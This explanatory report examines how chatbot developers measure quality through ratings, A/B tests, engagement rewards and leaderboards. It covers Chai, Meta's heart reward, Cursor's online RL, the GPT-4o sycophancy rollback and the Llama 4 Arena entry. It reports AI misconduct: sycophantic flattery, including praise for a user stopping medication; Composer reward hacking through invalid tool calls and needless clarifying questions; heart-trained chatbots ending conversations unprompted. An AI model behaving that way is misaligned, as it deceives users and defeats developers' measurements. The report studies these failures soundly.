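| Main reason | Share of users | Exchanges per session | Sessions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and other set features | 11.9% | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| General conversation | 31.2% | 17.7 | 4.0 |
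| Trolling | 16.1% | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 2.1% | 40.4 | 10.2 |

People who wanted friendship or romance had long sessions and returned often. Many of those seeking friendship seemed to be young and struggling socially, so their frequent visits could mean that Zo was helping them or that they had nobody else to talk to. Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive, used it slightly more than people who came for ordinary conversation. In one attack lasting about a week, nearly 1,000 trolls sent almost 200,000 messages, which would make the week look very successful if measured by total use. Brinkman and Grudin warn that their data can't settle whether designers should encourage shorter conversations to improve retention.

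### Who rates, and what they are rating

Ratings of the task assistant clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly gave feedback after very good or very bad experiences. This selection could make approval rates differ even when satisfaction is the same. In a hypothetical example, 70% of Claude's users are satisfied whether or not a conversation could distort their beliefs. In ordinary conversations, 1% of satisfied users and 0.6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so about 80% of ratings are positive. In conversations that validate a cherished belief, satisfied users feel more grateful and 1.5% of them leave a rating. If dissatisfied users still rate at 0.6%, about 85% of ratings are positive.

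The mix of people who rate can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave feedback about them. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated sample even if they had not become more common. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

A rating can reflect the whole conversation or the user's mood more than the answer being rated. The Claude study graded everything before the rated message, so a flagged exchange could have occurred long before the answer that received a thumbs-up. Chirpy Cardinal's ratings were lower when users gave more commands. Its developers suggest that users gave more commands because they were already dissatisfied, in which case obeying fewer commands would not have improved the ratings.

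Even perfectly representative ratings would cover only the answers people received. A parent with a screaming child who gave a thumbs-up to firm instructions might have liked a gentler version just as much, or more. A developer can't tell which from Claude's logs, because each user saw and rated only one answer. To find out whether an answer's style changes approval, the developer has to assign different answers at random to similar users.

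## Live experiments on users of deployed chatbots

An A/B test randomly assigns each user one version of a chatbot, so the groups should be similar in everything else, including why people use the chatbot and how readily they click buttons. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

Without random assignment, a developer can't separate the effect of an update from the effects of other changes. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a chat system for analysing sports data. Its developers compared people who used the original version in July 2026 with people who used an improved one in October. The share who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October. The new version may have helped, but sports seasons also start and end between July and October, and the October users may have been keener to begin with.

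### How a test works

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave a new model to 10% of traffic, kept another 10% on the current model, and compared the two groups over a week on two metrics. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in that week, such as days, in which a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. The lift is the percentage by which the new model's figure on either metric exceeds the current model's.

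Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never start a chat. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in the control group send 10 messages each, so depth is 10. In an equally large group using the new model, 40 people also send 10 messages each, and another 10 people send 2 each. Depth falls by 16%, to 8.4, although the total number of messages rises by 5%.

Retention takes longer to measure. To find out how many people are still active after 30 days, a developer has to wait 30 days and keep each user on the same version throughout. It also takes many users, because each one contributes a single yes or no. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

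n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the share of users who return and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. With this many users, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of users normally return, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,600 users per group. Detecting a rise to 10.2% takes 360,000.

Developers therefore prefer faster metrics, but even tests that use them are scarce. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that each test in one programme at Meta took seven days and that a typical test could settle only a few of the comparisons teams wanted.

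### Chai: longer conversations or more return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on Chai, an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send. The Chai team measured what users did, whereas Pang and colleagues, who selected BlenderBot's replies in a similar way, had people judge the results.

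The labels for the reward model came from ordinary use of the chatbot. One version of the model counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, another if the user did not ask for a new reply, and a third only if both were true. In the main test, a separate group of new users used the chatbot with each version for 30 days, while a control group used the same chatbot without a reward model. The table shows changes relative to the control group.

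| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users retried | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the last two may not differ, but both are well above the first. Brinkman and Grudin had noticed that the people who had the longest chats with Zo did not return most often, but they could not tell why. Chai's test is stronger evidence that a developer can lengthen conversations without a matching gain in return visits. The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer alongside a rise in retention of more than 30%, but the reward model that produced that rise lengthened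 conversations by only 16.8%.

Avoiding bad replies seems to have lengthened conversations more than finding the very best ones. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while one that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

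Labels from user behaviour are also easy to collect in large numbers. As the training data grew from 62,000 to 24 million examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with only 5 for a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model.

Conversation length is an awkward metric, however, because a few very long conversations could swing the average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The team therefore counted only conversations with up to 100 messages. This steadies the average, but a reward model that extended a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would remove it from the calculation.

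Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. An A/B test measures the effect of every difference between two versions, including speed.

### Meta's heart reactions

Chai used its reward model only to choose among replies, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a similar signal to train the chatbot itself. Their signal was the heart that users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give them when a conversation is ending.

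The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million examples in which messages with hearts were over-represented, at 10% of the data. Given a message with a heart and a message without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. The team then had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in heart reactions when that version went live. But the developers had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate once a chatbot is trained to score well on them.

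To test that, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward. The team randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
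|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or about 280 extra hearts per million. The 95% confidence interval for its relative gain is 19% to 37%, and the moderate version's is 0.7% to 19%. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but the team randomised users, and one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. If clustering raised the variance by even 17%, the moderate version's interval would include zero, though the aggressive version's gain is much more secure.

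Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for reward scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means that a typical answer from the aggressive version would beat a baseline answer about 44% of the time, compared with 48% for the moderate version. The losses still matter, because annotators judge helpfulness at least partly by whether an answer does what the user asked.

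The optimised versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people often react to a message as they leave. Training made the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not users wanted to leave. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and a high-scoring response was to say it had been nice chatting and wish them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive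 version said goodbye repeatedly. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

These farewells probably explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the usual rate, the additional farewells would raise the overall rate by about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. A developer who removed the farewells would fix the obvious fault but keep most of the other changes, which may or may not have helped users.

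### Do hearts bring people back?

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. They compared users' feedback on their first day with Meta AI with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds.

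Users chose whether to give hearts, so the hearts may only identify people who would have returned anyway. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI companion is likely to give hearts on the first day and come back the next week, whatever the chatbot writes. The team adjusted for how many prompts and image requests people made on the first day, but those numbers don't measure how much someone likes chatbots or how lonely they are.

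In the live test, the aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points, not 10. Even if hearts caused people to return and the association held at that scale, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. The chatbot's new tone could have raised or lowered retention in other ways, but the team reported only the change in hearts from the live test.

### Higher scores and worse results

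Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict reactions to Meta's characters, but decided against using the predictions directly in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up reactions also clustered around thanks and goodbyes, and their frequency varied so much between topics that a model could predict them well by recognising the topic instead of judging the reply. The team used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators' comparisons for reinforcement learning.

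This did not rule out overoptimisation. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the version they replaced, raising breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from users, the reward model had scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with a win rate of 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

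Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laboratory. The live evidence comes from real people using a product, but it covers only one version, and emoji use had surged at about the same time. The gains also have several possible causes. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% on its own, so some of the growth came from new features rather than better conversation.

Predictions can even be the opposite of live results. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on whether users of a Meta assistant came back for a new session within six hours, then compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later A/B tests. When the two models were of similar capability, the classifier never predicted a gain where the test found a clear loss, or the reverse. When one model was in a higher capability tier, the classifier made 32 firm predictions, and 31 were in the wrong direction.

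Combining the classifier's score with other information, including which model was in the higher tier, removed all of these errors. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the tier, because it accounted for the whole correction in direction in an earlier batch of tests. A classifier trained on real users' behaviour may therefore predict the effects of small changes fairly well but those of large changes very badly, which is a good reason to keep running live tests. Han and colleagues predicted hearts more successfully, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict.

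### Training on accepted code

Programmers' reactions to suggested code are easier to interpret. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it provides far more feedback than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

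0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect fresh data. In 2025, a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw far fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, every 100 old suggestions meant 25 acceptances and 75 rejections, while the new model would produce about 25 acceptances and 54 rejections.

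Cursor extended the approach in 2026 to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious faults. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone can change how people behave, so some of the drop in complaints may be due to faster responses rather than better code.

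Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in Composer. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and training originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise code Composer had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's predicted thumbs-up ratings instead discouraged clarifying questions, and neither signal measured whether a question was worth asking.

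### Why code is a firmer signal

Giving a heart takes no effort and has no consequences, but a programmer who accepts bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. The programmer can run the code and will often delete it if it fails, so whether an edit remains in the code reflects some experience of using it, much like the delayed judgments that Liang and colleagues simulated for shoppers. Selection bias is also less of a problem than with thumb ratings, because everyone who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't.

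Even so, recording a rejection takes some guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. A user who spent 15 seconds checking a suggestion before accepting it would be counted as rejecting it. Training on such data could favour code that looks right at a glance.

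Acceptance can also mean that a suggestion was just good enough. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that people sometimes accept code because editing it would be more work, which would bias training towards code that is nearly right. Some faults also take much longer than five hours to appear. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and the edit would meanwhile count as a success. Conversely, a programmer may delete good code because the plan has changed.

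### Blind comparisons on live traffic

Developers can also compare two models' answers to the same live prompt, without telling the judge which model wrote each one. This usually takes fewer judgments than an A/B test, because differences between prompts affect both answers equally. But this method measures a preference between individual answers, so it can't show how people's use of the chatbot changes over days or weeks.

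xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports such a test. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI gradually introduced early builds of Grok 4.1 without announcing them, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. That is a large margin for an update, but xAI did not say who the judges were, how many comparisons it ran or how it counted ties.

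It matters who judged the live comparisons because xAI had used AI graders to train Grok 4.1's style, personality and helpfulness. If similar graders judged the comparisons, the result would partly show that Grok 4.1 had learned to produce what its graders rewarded. Judgments by users would be better evidence of what users like, though perhaps only of what those more willing to judge like.

One of xAI's examples shows the kind of change that might raise a model's win rate. A user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The old model offers sympathy and asks for a favourite memory. The new one writes a longer reply about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and ends with a heart symbol. Many grieving people might well prefer the new reply, and it is reasonable to want comfort from a chatbot. But a preference for the warmer reply is little evidence of which model gives better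 tax advice, and an overall win rate combines both kinds of request. xAI measured false claims separately and reported a significant reduction.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, but it gives no preference rate from live traffic. An error rate can't substitute for a preference rate, or vice versa, because people may prefer a less accurate answer or fail to notice a more accurate one.

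### The metric and the person

A well-run A/B test is the best evidence that a change to a chatbot caused a change in a metric. In such tests, Chai's reward models brought more people back, and Meta's heart reward produced more hearts. Random assignment rules out the explanation that different kinds of people used each version, but it doesn't help interpret the metric.

If each answer solves a user's problem with probability p, and users keep asking until they succeed, they will need 1/p messages on average. A chatbot that succeeds 80% of the time takes 1.25 messages, and one that succeeds half the time takes 2. An A/B test would correctly show that the worse chatbot lengthened conversations by 60%. Real users sometimes give up, which could shrink or even reverse the effect. Conversation length alone therefore would not show which chatbot had helped more.

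Return visits have the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare" and that their six-hour measure can't distinguish people who return because the assistant was useful from people who return because it wasn't. They recommend using predicted engagement to decide which models to test, and live experiments and human review to decide which to release. OpenAI had A/B results for the April 2025 update that it withdrew because of its flattery, so a live test doesn't guarantee a good decision either.

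Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it, while treating everyone else well. A live test of such a chatbot could still show a sizable average improvement. Splitting the results by type of user would help only if the developer already knew which users to look for and measured something that would reveal the harm. Hearts and return visits would not reveal it, because those users liked the chatbot's responses.

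## The GPT-4o update and the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, two companies had problems with models that people had preferred in side-by-side tests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. Meta took second place on a public leaderboard with a specially tuned version of Llama 4, not the one it had released. The basic facts of both cases are well documented, but the evidence about their causes is weaker.

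### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication and got a reply that began, "I am so proud of you". Users chose which replies to post online, so examples like this don't show how often the model behaved this way.

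OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they had no measurements to support this. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

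*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, gives more detail from interviews with over 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

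The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that, according to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a reason to stop the release.

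In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But if HH also increased daily return visits, judging it by those visits instead of clicks would not have prevented the mistake.

It is harder to explain why users liked HH in the test but complained loudly after its release. People who complain on social media, like people who click thumbs, are not a random sample of users, so most users may have liked HH. People may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it later, or stop enjoying it once they discover that the chatbot flatters everyone. OpenAI has not published data that would settle this.

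### Which change caused the flattery?

The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and the extra reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scored an honest answer 0.30 above a flattering one, and that three changes each cut this lead by 0.12. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and even a small lead can train the model to flatter consistently. Testing each change separately would miss this problem, because the honest answer still leads by 0.18 with any one change.

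Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. This is plausible, since Williams and colleagues produced similar behaviour in the laboratory by training on simulated thumbs ratings. The most direct way to confirm it would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, change nothing else and compare the two versions, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Its A/B test compared whole models, so it could not show which change was responsible.

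OpenAI went back from HH to GG, the version released in late March, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't explain GG's flattery. However, in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models, so GG may have learned from them in some other way.

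OpenAI also mentioned memory as a possible factor. It had seen cases in which stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Comparisons with the same bias

User signals other than thumbs ratings may also have shaped GPT-4o's behaviour. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI used a distilled form of their choices in training.

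People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously in Chatbot Arena, where visitors also choose between two answers, did far better than expected. One person called the effect on daily active users a "'wow' bump". OpenAI kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

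These details come mostly from unnamed sources, and OpenAI's explanation of the April failure mentions only thumbs ratings as the added reward. It is therefore established that OpenAI trained HH on thumbs ratings, but only reported that it trained GPT-4o on users' comparisons. The idea that the comparisons contributed to the flattery is an inference, though it fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena voters favoured answers that agreed with moral or interpersonal claims even when the claims were invalid.

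Comparisons avoid some of the problems with direct ratings, and asking a random sample of users to choose between answers reduces the bias from who volunteers a rating. But comparisons, like ratings, still depend on what users believe before they find out whether an answer was right. A user who believes a false claim may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with it, and may also choose that answer over a correction.

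In December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google. As an example, he wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like Chatbot Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) separately describes the memo and the eight-week effort that followed, but not the memo's instructions on user signals.

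### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

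OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives OpenAI's figures on sycophancy. In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These results depend on what OpenAI counted as sycophancy.

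Many users disliked the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Making the model safer could conflict with that goal, since the version OpenAI had withdrawn for flattery had reportedly been better at bringing people back.

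OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports. That would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had the same roughly 800 million weekly users as in late 2025. The low share doesn't show how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because newer models had replaced it as the default.

According to TechRound, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 reduced another habit, "teaser-style phrasing", such as promising to reveal something surprising if the user continues. Such phrases could easily make conversations longer, but their appearance alone doesn't show that OpenAI had rewarded longer conversations.

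Evidence on the newest models is mixed and mostly informal. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that some users found ChatGPT as flattering as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood but accepted it after repeated pressure. The university added that companies had made substantial changes since the study. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. Emotional reliance is a related but separate problem, since a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still agree with a false claim.

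### Linking the model to serious harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. Transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion or gave dangerous advice, which is reason enough to fix the chatbot. They are weaker evidence that it caused the illness, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

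OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It made this estimate after releasing GPT-5, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of HH or GG. Some people experience psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, so to estimate how much GPT-4o contributed, researchers would need to know how many similar people became ill while using a less agreeable chatbot or none.

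### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed chatbots. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each answer. A win over a strong chatbot therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two chatbots can be ranked even if no visitor has compared them directly. On Arena's scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

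Hiding the models' names prevents voters from simply favouring a famous company, but not from favouring answers that agree with them.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the version available to them did not seem better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard and said they were updating their rules.

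The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard was tuned for human preference. Meta hasn't published its exact training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the high ranking came from a warmer style and how much from better answers. The public version didn't have this tuning, so the ranking was a poor guide for people choosing a model.

### Picking the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated Arena's wider practices using records of 2 million contests between 243 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. The team found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. They could not see those versions' final scores, so they did not show that Meta had entered the highest-scoring one.

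Picking the highest of several scores favours luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

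The dispute is about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between the simulated versions arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Arena's estimate is reasonable if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. Another 3,000 votes on the chosen model would halve that advantage. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of contests, though it can move a model past several close rivals.

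Real differences between versions can produce a larger gain that lasts as new votes come in, because it reflects what voters prefer. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

Arena considers this a benefit, because its tests help companies find their best models. That is true if voters tend to prefer the more useful models. OpenAI chose HH in much the same way, by testing several candidates on users and picking the one they liked most. Publishing the score of every candidate, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would make the ranking fairer to smaller companies, but all the companies could still learn to please the same voters.

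Willison objected that Arena's first reply ignored the incentive to submit many versions and publish only the best. In a longer response, Arena said it planned to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, subject to capacity. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### Training for the leaderboard

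Companies can also use Arena's data to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Recent data is especially useful because prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

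| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena's questions without improving more generally. Arena replied that an AI judge's verdicts on 500 fixed prompts don't represent live votes. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on similar prompts. But MMLU doesn't measure the quality of explanations or emails, so the flat scores don't rule out wider benefits.

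A ranking also depends on which questions people ask. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had four models compete on two kinds of task and made the second kind more common halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of the others, because its old results came mostly from the first kind. This matters for Arena because it had stopped showing most of its older models while its users' questions kept changing.

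### Correcting for style

Arena can adjust its scores for style, so that a model gains less from writing longer answers or using more headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × s)

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, and c is the effect of that difference on votes, which Arena estimates from all its contests. The ranking uses only the models' scores, r. Suppose a model wins 60% of its contests against a rival but writes longer answers, and the extra length alone would win 58% of contests between otherwise equal models. The adjusted scores would predict a win rate of 52%.

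This adjustment makes it harder to climb the ranking through formatting, but it can correct too much or too little. If longer answers win because they contain something useful, it removes some of the credit they deserve. It also corrects only for features that Arena measures. Length and formatting don't show whether an answer is true or merely agrees with the user, so a short, plain answer that confirms a voter's mistake would keep its advantage.

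## Trials that measure whether liked answers help

Arena voters never report whether the answer they chose worked. To compare what people like with what helps them, researchers have to assign people at random to different chatbots or tasks, ask for their opinions and then measure an outcome, such as their well-being or how long a job took. Few studies do all of this, and most of them are about personal advice.

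### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

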